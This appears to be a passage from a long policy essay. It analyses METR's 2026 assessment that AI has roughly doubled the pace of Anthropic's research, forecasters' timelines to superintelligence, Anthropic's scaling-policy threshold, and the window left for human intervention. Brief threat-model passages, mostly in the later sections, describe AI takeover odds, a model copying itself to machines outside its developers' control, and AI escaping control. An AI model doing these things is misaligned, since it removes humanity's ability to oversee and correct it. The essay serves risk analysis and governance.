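According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though researchers reported "signs of life" that might lead to such contributions soon. The measured speed-up therefore comes mainly from people working with AI, and may not reliably predict what happens once AI works without them.

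### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it aimed to protect confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

The redactions cover estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measurements, and details of forecasts and bottlenecks. The bottlenecks matter most for how much time there is to act. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Because of the redactions, an outsider who expects a chip shortage to slow AI progress soon can't check whether METR properly considered that possibility.

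METR's access was also limited, as it did not request or receive permission to try the unreleased models. Anthropic cancelled a planned check of how the company divides its computing power between capabilities and safety before METR had reached any conclusion. One member of the METR team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

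A second estimate provides some support. In August, Anthropic said in a public document that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one leading indicator in the private version. Both estimates are near 2, but they depend on records that only Anthropic can supply.

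The result surprised people who follow AI research closely. Mowshowitz notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 during 2026. The timing was also odd for Anthropic, because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for an industry slowdown while METR was still working on the assessment (Chan and Huamani, 2026, in the Associated Press report *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

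### From a doubled pace to a tenfold labour uplift

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that a doubled pace implies a much larger change for the researchers themselves, even though it is far below the tenfold and thirtyfold speed-ups in the earlier schedules. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and has not seen the unredacted version. Her argument has three steps.

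The first separates software from chips. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Suppose training compute and algorithms each used to contribute one unit of progress a year, two in all. If the total is now four units and training compute still contributes one, algorithms must contribute three, so they are improving three times as fast as before. If algorithms had supplied two-thirds of the earlier progress, they would now be improving two and a half times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for doubt about the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it.

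In the second step, she estimates how much more research labour this takes. She assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally, as in the square-root formula described earlier. Speeding up algorithms twofold with labour alone then takes four times as much labour, and speeding them up threefold takes nine times as much, which gives an uplift of four to nine.

The third step accounts for ideas getting harder to find, since faster progress uses up the easy ones sooner. Growth in staff and chips used to make up for this, but that growth is still at roughly its old rate, so AI has to contribute more every month to hold the new pace. Cotra thinks that after several months of this, the uplift must be above her initial range, at perhaps ten.

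A tenfold uplift in this sense means that a researcher does ten days' worth of thinking, reading and writing in one day. Ten researchers would achieve less than this because they get in one another's way, so Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have achieved the same speed-up by hiring any number of people.

Anthropic's employees gave a similar number in informal Slack polls, saying the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work in October. METR treated this as very loose evidence, and such self-estimates can be wrong. In its early-2025 trial, software developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

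The squaring in Cotra's second step also makes her answer very sensitive to the measured pace. The table applies her first two steps to other speeds, assuming that half of the earlier progress came from algorithms.

| Overall pace compared with before | Pace of software progress | Labour uplift needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| 1.4 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 1.7 | 2.4 | 6 |
| 2 | 3 | 9 |
| 3 | 5 | 25 |

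Using METR's figure of 1.4, from all developers, gives an uplift of about three. All of these rows are compatible with what METR published, so the tenfold figure is one reasonable reading of weak data.

### An estimate from lines of code

Thomas Kwa, also of METR, had reached a smaller number in July 2026 using a different method. Anthropic had disclosed that its contributors each merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024, and Kwa tried to estimate how much more research that represented.

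He assumed that researchers used to spend half their time writing code, that AI didn't help with the other half, and that they divided their time to produce as much research as possible. He also treated a new line of code as equal in quality and length to an old one. The same square-root formula, now combining code with everything else a researcher does, shows that eight times as much code gives √8, or about 2.8, times as much research per person.

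Kwa's result stays between about 2.7 and 2.9 whether coding replaces other work poorly or well, which is the usual weak point of such calculations. If it replaces other work poorly, researchers spend less time on coding as it gets faster. AI would then have to make coding about 23 times as fast to explain the eightfold output, and researchers would have gained a great deal of time for other things. If coding replaces other work well, they spend more time on it, and a fivefold speed-up per hour is enough to explain the same output.

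The uplift estimate depends much more on what the code is worth. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code has become 1.8 times as wordy, the uplift falls to about 2.1. One of Kwa's colleagues suggested that much of the code might also have very little value, leaving perhaps two and a half times as much useful code as before. That would put the uplift at 1.6.

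Kwa estimated an uplift of roughly 2.5, though others at METR disagreed. His estimate counts only help with coding, so it could easily be too low. In his formula, an uplift of 3.5 would double the overall pace, while Cotra's requires more because she first sets aside the growth in training compute. AI may have become much more useful between the spring, for which Kwa gives 2.5, and the autumn, for which Cotra gives 10, but part of the difference comes from their formulas.

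### Extrapolating to superintelligence

If researchers now do in a month what used to take them a year, better AI should soon make them even faster. Cotra says it is reasonable to expect this acceleration to continue by default. If the acceleration compounds, her "naive extrapolation" leads to superintelligence within a year.

The condition matters a lot because, in Cotra's third step, the uplift has to keep rising just to hold the pace steady, which works against compounding. The pace speeds up only if the uplift rises faster than that, which is the same as r being above 1, and one doubling isn't enough evidence to tell whether it is.

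Within days, the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that published the scenario *AI 2027*, estimated that METR's figures imply a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). That is five months ahead of the group's scenario. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the group's model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

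They then estimated when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive, using several methods:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Continue the recent trend in research taste (skill at choosing what to try) in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Continue the growth in employees' self-reported uplift | Mid-2028 |
| Continue the trend in how much of Anthropic's research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
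| Continue the trend in how much uplift each point on the capability index adds | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's simple model, if a software intelligence explosion happens | Some time in 2027 |
| The group's full model, keeping only simulated histories with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The agreement between the dates is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of the methods draw on METR's assessment or on Anthropic's figures about its own staff, and an error in those would move several dates together. The earliest date is also the least reliable. The forecasters got it by keeping only the few simulated histories that matched the new evidence. But their model had given the present situation less than a 4% chance, so more than its settings may be wrong. When they also required the histories to show a speed-up of only 1.2 in May, the date moved later. They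 looked into why the model's forecast had missed but reached no firm conclusion.

However, three of the simpler methods don't account for further automation speeding up research. If this feedback loop is already operating, their dates are too late.

All of the forecasters now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will also arrive before 2028. If the AI researcher arrived in the summer of 2027, that would leave about six months for AI able to do all white-collar work to follow.

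Eleven days after METR published, Paul Christiano told Patel there was a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year, meaning AI powerful enough to overthrow the government. He put the risk of an AI takeover in that year closer to 10% than 1%, and well above 10% if developers go ahead at full speed without precautions.

### Two forecasters who expect no explosion soon

In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at about 20%, while Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project put it above 50%.

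Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about whether a software intelligence explosion is likely. Erdil takes it to mean something like ten years of progress in six months, and thinks the evidence is too thin to give this more than a 10% to 20% chance over the next three years. Kokotajlo thinks companies are close to automating the whole research process. He thinks this is slightly more likely than not to happen in 2027, and that progress would then probably accelerate a lot. Both agreed that their probabilities are not hugely different, and that even Erdil's is high enough to call for a plan.

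Ramez Naam is more doubtful. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he calculates that the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times as strong as it is now to sustain itself. The rough estimate by Cunningham and colleagues, described earlier, was much higher, putting the loop at three-fifths of the required strength. Such a wide gap between the two estimates shows how uncertain the loop's current strength is.

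Naam's September essay, published before METR's assessment, argued in part that there were no signs of acceleration. METR's result counts against that, though less so if the true speed-up is 1.4. His other arguments are harder to dismiss. He points out that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources. METR's result doesn't rule this out, because the company it measured still had a growing supply of chips. Naam also argues that AI may have to keep improving just to maintain the present rate. Cotra uses the same idea to argue that the uplift must already be large.

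Naam still expects AI to progress incredibly fast compared with nearly any other technology. He adds that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be the next to do so.

### When automation arrives and how fast things move afterwards

These forecasts combine the question of when AI will be able to do all AI research with the question of how quickly progress would go from then on. Forecasters can give the same probability of superintelligence by some date even if their answers to these questions are very different.

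Two people who both put the chance of superintelligence within a year at one in three can still disagree about how fast the transition would be. One might think that full automation is unlikely in that time but would lead to superintelligence in weeks. The other might be almost sure that full automation will come in the spring but doubt that progress would speed up much after that.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, treats the two questions separately. METR's assessment, taken at face value, strongly changed his view on the first question. AI is speeding up research much more than he had realised, and it is improving faster, so full automation is probably closer. His view changed less on the second question, which depends on a loop with three links.

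- *Better AI provides more research labour.* Davidson thinks that this link is much stronger than he had believed. About two years' worth of progress on the index seems to have produced a very large increase in labour.
- *More labour produces more research, even without extra chips.* Here he moved only slightly. A doubled pace counts against the most extreme view of the chip shortage, in which extra labour hardly helps. In the harsher of the two formulas given earlier, for example, labour could never make software progress more than twice as fast, whereas Cotra's calculation puts it at about three times. But a milder shortage that limits research to several times its present pace would not have shown up yet.
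- *More research produces better AI.* This link looks a little stronger to him, because some of the speed-up seems to have come from progress getting easier rather than from extra effort.

The second and third links can partly substitute for each other. If AI did not cause the acceleration, and neither hiring nor experiment compute sped up sharply, then a given amount of research must now yield more than it used to. That would also make the loop stronger.

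Davidson concludes that the evidence favours accelerating progress, but that the outcome could still go either way. He is less confident than the AI Futures Project. In an earlier version of the post, he wrote that full automation would make AI progress two to three times as fast even if it did not accelerate further, and that society could not handle even that pace.

### How far a doubled pace is from a window of weeks

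At twice the old pace, three years of AI progress takes a year and a half, so people would have just weeks to act only if they noticed very late.

For the transition itself to take weeks, research has to go much faster than it does now. Cotra's reasoning implies that Anthropic's software progress is roughly three times as fast as it used to be. In the section on compounding, a thousandfold gain takes nine months from that starting speed, twelve weeks from ten times the old speed, and four weeks from thirty times. By her rule that the labour uplift must be the square of the speedup, the two faster schedules need uplifts of 100 and 900. The present uplift is perhaps ten, so it would have to grow another tenfold to ninetyfold.

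Full automation might supply that, but METR measured a company in which humans still direct the research, so its result can't show how large the step to full automation would be. It also can't show what would happen on a fixed stock of chips, because Anthropic's training runs could still grow during the measured year, and some of its gains may have come from methods that work best at larger scale.

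We also can't tell from the data whether progress sped up once or will keep speeding up. METR's main estimate compares a steady rate before October 2025 with a different steady rate after it. If the new rate continues, a superhuman AI researcher will arrive sooner, but there is no reason yet to expect that we'd have only weeks to act. If the speed of software progress has instead tripled within a year and keeps tripling every year, it will be nine times what it was before by October 2027 and 27 times by October 2028. In that case, the twelve-week schedule becomes possible in about a year.

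More model scores would help distinguish the two paths, but they arrive slowly. METR needed a year of scores and eleven weeks inside the company to find that the pace had probably doubled, and its estimates still ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace. If research went from three times its old pace to ten times within a couple of months, a similar assessment might not be finished until most of the progress had already happened.

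## When the window opens and how the premises combine

Even if the final phase is fast, people may see the acceleration build for years beforehand, because AI will speed up research a little before it speeds it up a lot. If they act on those early signs, it matters much less whether the final phase takes weeks or months.

### The case for years of warning

Paul Christiano made this argument in a 2018 essay, *Takeoff speeds*. He reasoned that before anyone builds an AI that is excellent at improving AI, people will already be widely using one that is mediocre at it. He expected the effects to show in the economy, with world output doubling over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. A four-year doubling requires growth of about 19% a year, which no government could overlook.

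In 2023, Davidson quantified a similar view in a model that the blog Astral Codex Ten reviewed. He estimated how much more effective compute it would take to train an AI that can do all human jobs than one that can do 20% of them, weighted by economic value. His estimates ranged from ten to a billion times as much, with most weight around ten thousand. In the model, progress between these two levels accelerates because investors fund larger training runs and AI helps with the research.

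In Davidson's central result, AI took about three years to go from 20% of jobs to all of them. He expected it to far surpass people at nearly every mental task 1 to 12 months after that. He thought "slow takeoff" was a poor name for this, because progress can be gradual and still very fast.

In this model, a government would have three or four years if it acted when AI could do 20% of jobs, and 1 to 12 months if it waited until AI could do all of them. But the 20% mark is hard to see, because companies would need time to adapt the AI to each job and employment figures would lag behind what AI is capable of. Astral Codex Ten remarked in the review that the forecast would be less worrying if we could be sure that AI couldn't already do 20% of jobs.

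Christiano's economic signal may not come in time either. World output has not grown anywhere near 19% a year, yet he now gives a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year. If that happens, AI research will have accelerated inside a few companies before the warning sign he described in 2018 appeared in the economy.

### What the signs looked like in spring 2026

The main reply to the gradual view is that early signs can have several explanations. The spring of 2026 is a good test of this because later measurements show what was probably happening then.

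Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 less than three months after Opus 4.5, and announced the much stronger Mythos about two months later. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, asked whether an acceleration had begun. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, noted that on Anthropic's version of the capability index, Mythos represented about six months of progress in two. He considered four explanations:

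- The result was a fluke, or Anthropic was catching up after lagging behind on the index.
- Anthropic had made an unusually large training run that it could not keep repeating. Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggested a model about five times as large.
- AI had learned general skills in planning and correcting errors, which would let it move quickly from long tasks to much longer ones.
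- AI had made Anthropic's researchers so productive that a feedback loop had started.

Todd found the fluke and the large training run most plausible. He doubted the feedback loop because the reported productivity gains were too small. Anthropic's staff said Mythos made them about four times as productive, while Ryan Greenblatt estimated 1.6 times. Todd calculated that the gain Greenblatt estimated would speed up overall AI progress by only about 1.2 times.

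He also looked at chip rental prices, a sign that no company can redact. If AI workers become more valuable, companies should be willing to pay more for the chips that run them. Rental prices had usually fallen by about 30% a year, but they had just risen by 30% in four months. That could have been the start of a lasting rise, or customers might just have been buying a lot of AI coding help.

In its November assessment, METR dates the start of Anthropic's faster progress to October 2025. By that measure, the acceleration was about six months old when Todd concluded that it was too early to tell. METR also ruled out faster growth in training compute, so a single large run can't explain the whole trend. Todd's caution was still reasonable, because METR thinks factors other than AI played a large part at first, and its evidence includes unreleased models that he could not have known about.

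People used to expect more time after seeing the same signs than they do now. Todd reported that in the AI Futures Project's default model, takeoff came about two years after a 1.2-fold speed-up. By November, all of the group's forecasters expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027.

Christiano and Davidson were therefore right that signs would appear before full automation, but the signs did not force anyone to act. If a government had halted AI research in April 2026, it would have relied on evidence that a well-informed observer attributed mainly to chance or a big training run.

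### A threshold agreed in advance

People can reduce such arguments by deciding beforehand which sign will count, as Anthropic did in its safety policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (Anthropic, 2026) took effect on 8 July, and *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains the policy's threshold for automated research.

Anthropic can meet the threshold with a single model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which is close to full automation. It can also meet the threshold much earlier if AI doubles the pace of progress, so that models improve as much in one year as they would in two at the baseline pace. The baseline is demanding because Anthropic compares the new pace with both the progress it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help.

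It must also be plausible that automation, rather than extra staff or chips, explains a substantial part of the doubling, and it must seem likely that progress will accelerate even more if the trend continues. The policy counts a doubling that Anthropic expects as well as one it observes.

In the autumn, informed people applied this threshold and reached different answers. METR published its view in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which refers to the threshold as Anthropic's "early warning threshold".

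| Date | Who judged | What they considered | Has Anthropic met the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic | Models up to 15 July | No, the speed-up is less than twofold |
| 5 November | METR | The same models, with Anthropic's private figures | Plausibly, though most researchers lean towards no |
| 6 November | Cotra | Progress up to October | Yes |
| 9 November | Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5.2 by itself | No, but this is uncertain |
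| 10 November | Anthropic | Expected future models and the overall pace | Yes |

Some of these answers are compatible because they concern different things. Progress could have been slightly below double in July and above double in October. Anthropic could also judge that one model had not met the threshold but that its research as a whole soon would.

Other differences come from how people read the definition. METR's public estimate compares recent progress with the average pace from March 2024 to October 2025. If Anthropic's fastest sustained pace was 20% above that average, progress at twice the average would be only about 1.7 times the fastest pace. Cotra mentions the stricter baseline of the fastest sustained pace, but concludes from METR's findings that Anthropic has probably passed the threshold.

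The answer also depends on how much of the speed-up AI must have caused. Lifland and colleagues attribute only a 1.7-fold speed-up to AI alone, so the answer is no if AI by itself must have doubled the pace. But the policy requires only that AI plausibly explain a substantial part of the speed-up, and the same evidence supports a yes by that standard.

The July figures were also extremely close to the threshold of 2. Brinsa reports that METR, which had calculated 1.97, thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The measurement could easily be wrong by a fifth, so it can't distinguish 1.97 from 2.

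More openness would help outsiders but would not settle everything, since even people with full access disagreed. METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to put it together.

### How Anthropic changed its answer

Anthropic's answer changed quickly. Mowshowitz notes that in late September the company estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. In its share-sale prospectus, filed on 26 October, it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened, and said it might "imminently" meet the threshold. Eight days later it said it had done so.

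Zinner found no separate announcement of this in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The company explained in the filing that much of its evidence comes from "lagging indicators". A model's test scores show how productive the research behind it was, but only after that research is over. This is a good reason to act on expected progress, but doing so makes the decision harder to check, because Anthropic doesn't say which future models it has in mind or how much acceleration it expects from them.

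If Anthropic crossed the threshold by 15 July, as METR says it may have, the company took up to seventeen weeks to say so. Seventeen weeks is longer than the twelve-week schedule for a thousandfold gain described earlier.

Meeting the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop. Its policy calls for recording critical development work, using AI to watch for threats from staff and AI systems, and more ambitious security research. The policy also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". On 10 November, the company was still evaluating what meeting the threshold implied.

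### Three times to start the clock

The window for action can start at the first measured acceleration, at a threshold agreed in advance, or at full automation. The choice of starting point can change the window's length from weeks to more than a year, even if the technology develops in the same way.

Suppose full automation arrives on 1 July 2027, in line with several of the AI Futures Project's estimates for a superhuman AI researcher. Suppose also that people can no longer change the outcome once software is a thousand times as efficient. In the section on compounding, that gain took four weeks, twelve weeks or nine months, depending on whether research started at 30, 10 or 3 times its old speed. The table takes the end of April 2026 as the date of the first unusual scores.

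| When the window opens | Window if the gain takes 4 weeks | If it takes 12 weeks | If it takes 9 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| First unusual scores, April 2026 | 15 months | 17 months | 23 months |
| Anthropic's threshold, 10 November 2026 | 9 months | 10 months | 17 months |
| Full automation, July 2027 | 4 weeks | 12 weeks | 9 months |

If the window is measured from full automation, its length depends almost entirely on the speed of the explosion, but if it is measured from April 2026, a nearly tenfold difference in speed changes its length by only about half. Anyone willing to act early therefore has less reason to worry about r or the starting speed-up, but more reason to worry about false alarms.

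An agreed threshold is a compromise between the risk of a false alarm and the risk of acting too late, and it could be set lower or higher. A threshold at 1.3 times the old pace would have opened the window earlier, but METR's alternative analyses range from 1.1 to 2.9, so Anthropic could have met it by mistake. A threshold at three times the old pace would leave little doubt about the acceleration, but possibly too little time to act. The wording also matters. Anthropic had to clarify its definition in April 2026 after readers found the language about doubling unclear.

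Full automation of AI research is the easiest starting point for the window to justify, but it is also the latest. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the argument inadequate, partly because it missed the possibility that research could accelerate substantially before full automation. METR also thought the staff survey used to support the argument was too small and loosely worded to provide much evidence about risk, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no.

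Governments can treat the window as opening at different times for different measures. Placing an auditor inside a company does little harm if the alarm is false, so unusual test scores may be enough to justify it. Halting research on a false alarm would do much more harm, and governments will reasonably want stronger evidence before they do it. An auditor appointed in April could also have shortened the seventeen weeks.

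### When intervention stops working

The window can close before AI progress peaks, and different kinds of intervention stop working at different times.

Delaying a product's release helps when the danger comes from customers using it. Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). A pause like this doesn't address the danger from a model that is already doing research inside the company. Anthropic's six-week delay of its next main training run affects that research more directly, but AI could still improve through post-training.

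Halting only the leading company gains time until its closest rival catches up, or about two months if that rival is two months behind. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, infers from the prospectus that Anthropic won't slow frontier development on its own. In his reading, the company's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. A government could order Anthropic to slow down, but if the closest rival is abroad, it would also need an agreement with the rival's government.

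Theft could remove the lead overnight. A large model's weights can fit on a single disk, and shutting down the original doesn't remove a stolen copy. The same is true if a model copies itself onto machines its developers don't control. Governments could still try to restrict the chips that any copy needs, but they would have to find and control far more chips.

People may also lose the ability to intervene selectively. Anthropic warns in its filing that it may lose sight of some of its own processes, which could become hard for any group of humans to understand and control. Staff who no longer understand the research can still switch everything off, but they can't find the dangerous part and keep the rest. Because a full shutdown would sacrifice much more than a targeted correction, executives and officials would probably hesitate longer over it, at a time when every week matters.

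If a tenfold gain in software efficiency is enough for an AI to escape human control, the window for action closes about halfway through each schedule. That leaves people about six weeks in the twelve-week schedule, two weeks in the four-week schedule, and a little over four months in the nine-month schedule.

The point of no return could also come later. Reed argues that AI trained in a data centre would lack many skills it needs in the outside world. If so, software could reach its peak while people still controlled the power supply, the factories and the armed forces, and the window would stay open longer than any of these schedules allows.

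### Putting the premises together

The next table combines the premises. Every row starts at full automation, and "time" means how long it takes to make software a thousand times as efficient on the same chips. At the recent pace of software progress, this would take nearly four years. The last column shows how much of that time would be left if outsiders learned of full automation six weeks late and the point of no return came at the end of the period.

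| Starting speed-up | Wait for training runs | Limit from experiments | Does research wait for human review? | Time | Left after a six-week delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 times | None | No cap on the pace | No | 4 weeks | Nothing |
| 10 times | None | No cap | No | 12 weeks | 6 weeks |
| 10 times | First run takes 30 days | No cap | No | About 6 months | 4½ months |
| 3 times | None | No cap | No | 9 months | 7½ months |
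| 5 times | None | Pace can't exceed 5 times | No | 9 months | 7½ months |
| 10 times, then slowing down | None | No cap | No | 2 years | 23 months |
| 2 times | Any | Any | Yes | Nearly 2 years | 22 months |

Most of the durations come from earlier sections, but two needed extra assumptions. For the 30-day run, the table doubles the twelve weeks to about six months, because runs of that length at least doubled the time in Davidson's retraining model. His figures are for the whole explosion, and much of the delay comes early, so six months may be too short for a thousandfold gain. The row where progress slows assumes that r is 0.7, so each doubling takes 35% longer than the last. New chips would arrive within that row's two years and speed progress up again.

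The fivefold cap comes from the elasticity of 0.7 that Erdil and Barnett took from manufacturing, while the fastest row requires an elasticity close to 1.

The next table shows which of the five premises a short window needs, if people notice full automation immediately.

| Premise | Needed for weeks? | Needed for months? |
|---|---|---|
| Research effort compounds | Partly: progress must not slow down much | Partly: a high starting speed can make up for slowing |
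| Gains need not wait for new training runs | Yes | No |
| Many copies can start at once on existing chips | Yes, with almost no limit from experiments | Yes, but a moderate limit is compatible with it |
| The process can run unseen | No | No |
| Humans cannot review the work in time | Yes, and the company goes ahead anyway | Yes, unless review slows research only a little |

Compounding matters less than the debate suggests. If progress holds steady at 30 times the old pace, a thousandfold gain takes about seven weeks. If it starts at that pace but slows, with r at 0.7, the same gain takes eight months. Even without runaway progress in the strict sense, the window could therefore be only months, or only weeks if the first jump is large enough.

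Neither requires secrecy, but secrecy can produce a window of weeks without the extreme assumptions about speed. If a company takes nine months to achieve the gain and outsiders find out after eight, they have one month to act. Outsiders may find out late even if nobody hides anything. With a delay like the seventeen weeks at Anthropic, a nine-month transition would leave about five months, and a twelve-week transition would be over before anyone announced that it had begun.

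The months outcome is much more robust than the weeks outcome. It could still happen with month-long training runs, a fairly severe shortage of compute for experiments, or a starting speed-up of only three times, though probably not with all three together. The most reliable way to stretch the transition to years is for research to wait for people. Chip shortages and diminishing returns can also do this, but nobody can choose how severe they are, whereas companies and governments can decide whether research waits for review.

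### Why multiplying the odds would mislead

Multiplying the premises' probabilities gives the chance that all of them hold only if the premises are independent. Suppose someone thinks a window of weeks needs three technical conditions, each with a 40% chance: large gains without new training runs, experiments that need few chips, and returns high enough to keep the pace from falling. If the three were independent, the chance that all of them hold would be about 6%.

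The three obstacles are linked because each depends on whether good ideas work only at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues found that two scale-dependent ideas accounted for most of the progress they could reconstruct. If future progress is similar, which Davidson thinks is possible, researchers will need large experiments and large training runs, and returns on a fixed stock of chips will be lower than past data suggest. If scale matters little, all three obstacles will be smaller.

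Suppose there is a 40% chance that scale matters little. In that case each condition has an 80% chance of holding, and otherwise each has about a 13% chance. Each condition still has a 40% chance overall, but the chance that all three hold is now about 21%, more than three times the result from multiplying. These numbers are invented, but whenever one cause makes several conditions likely together, multiplying their separate probabilities understates the chance that they all hold.

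Competition also links the other premises. A company that fears its rivals has a reason to stop waiting for human review, move chips from customers to research, and keep its best model to itself. The faster its AI works, the more the company gains from leaving people out, so a large starting speed-up also makes weak review more likely.

However, some routes to rapid AI progress are easier for outsiders to notice. If a company takes chips from its customers to run a million AI researchers, customers lose access and the price of renting chips may rise. If it needs a huge new training run, it has to reserve a data centre, which outsiders can also watch for. The fastest route avoids both signs if the company already has enough chips for research and improves its models after training.
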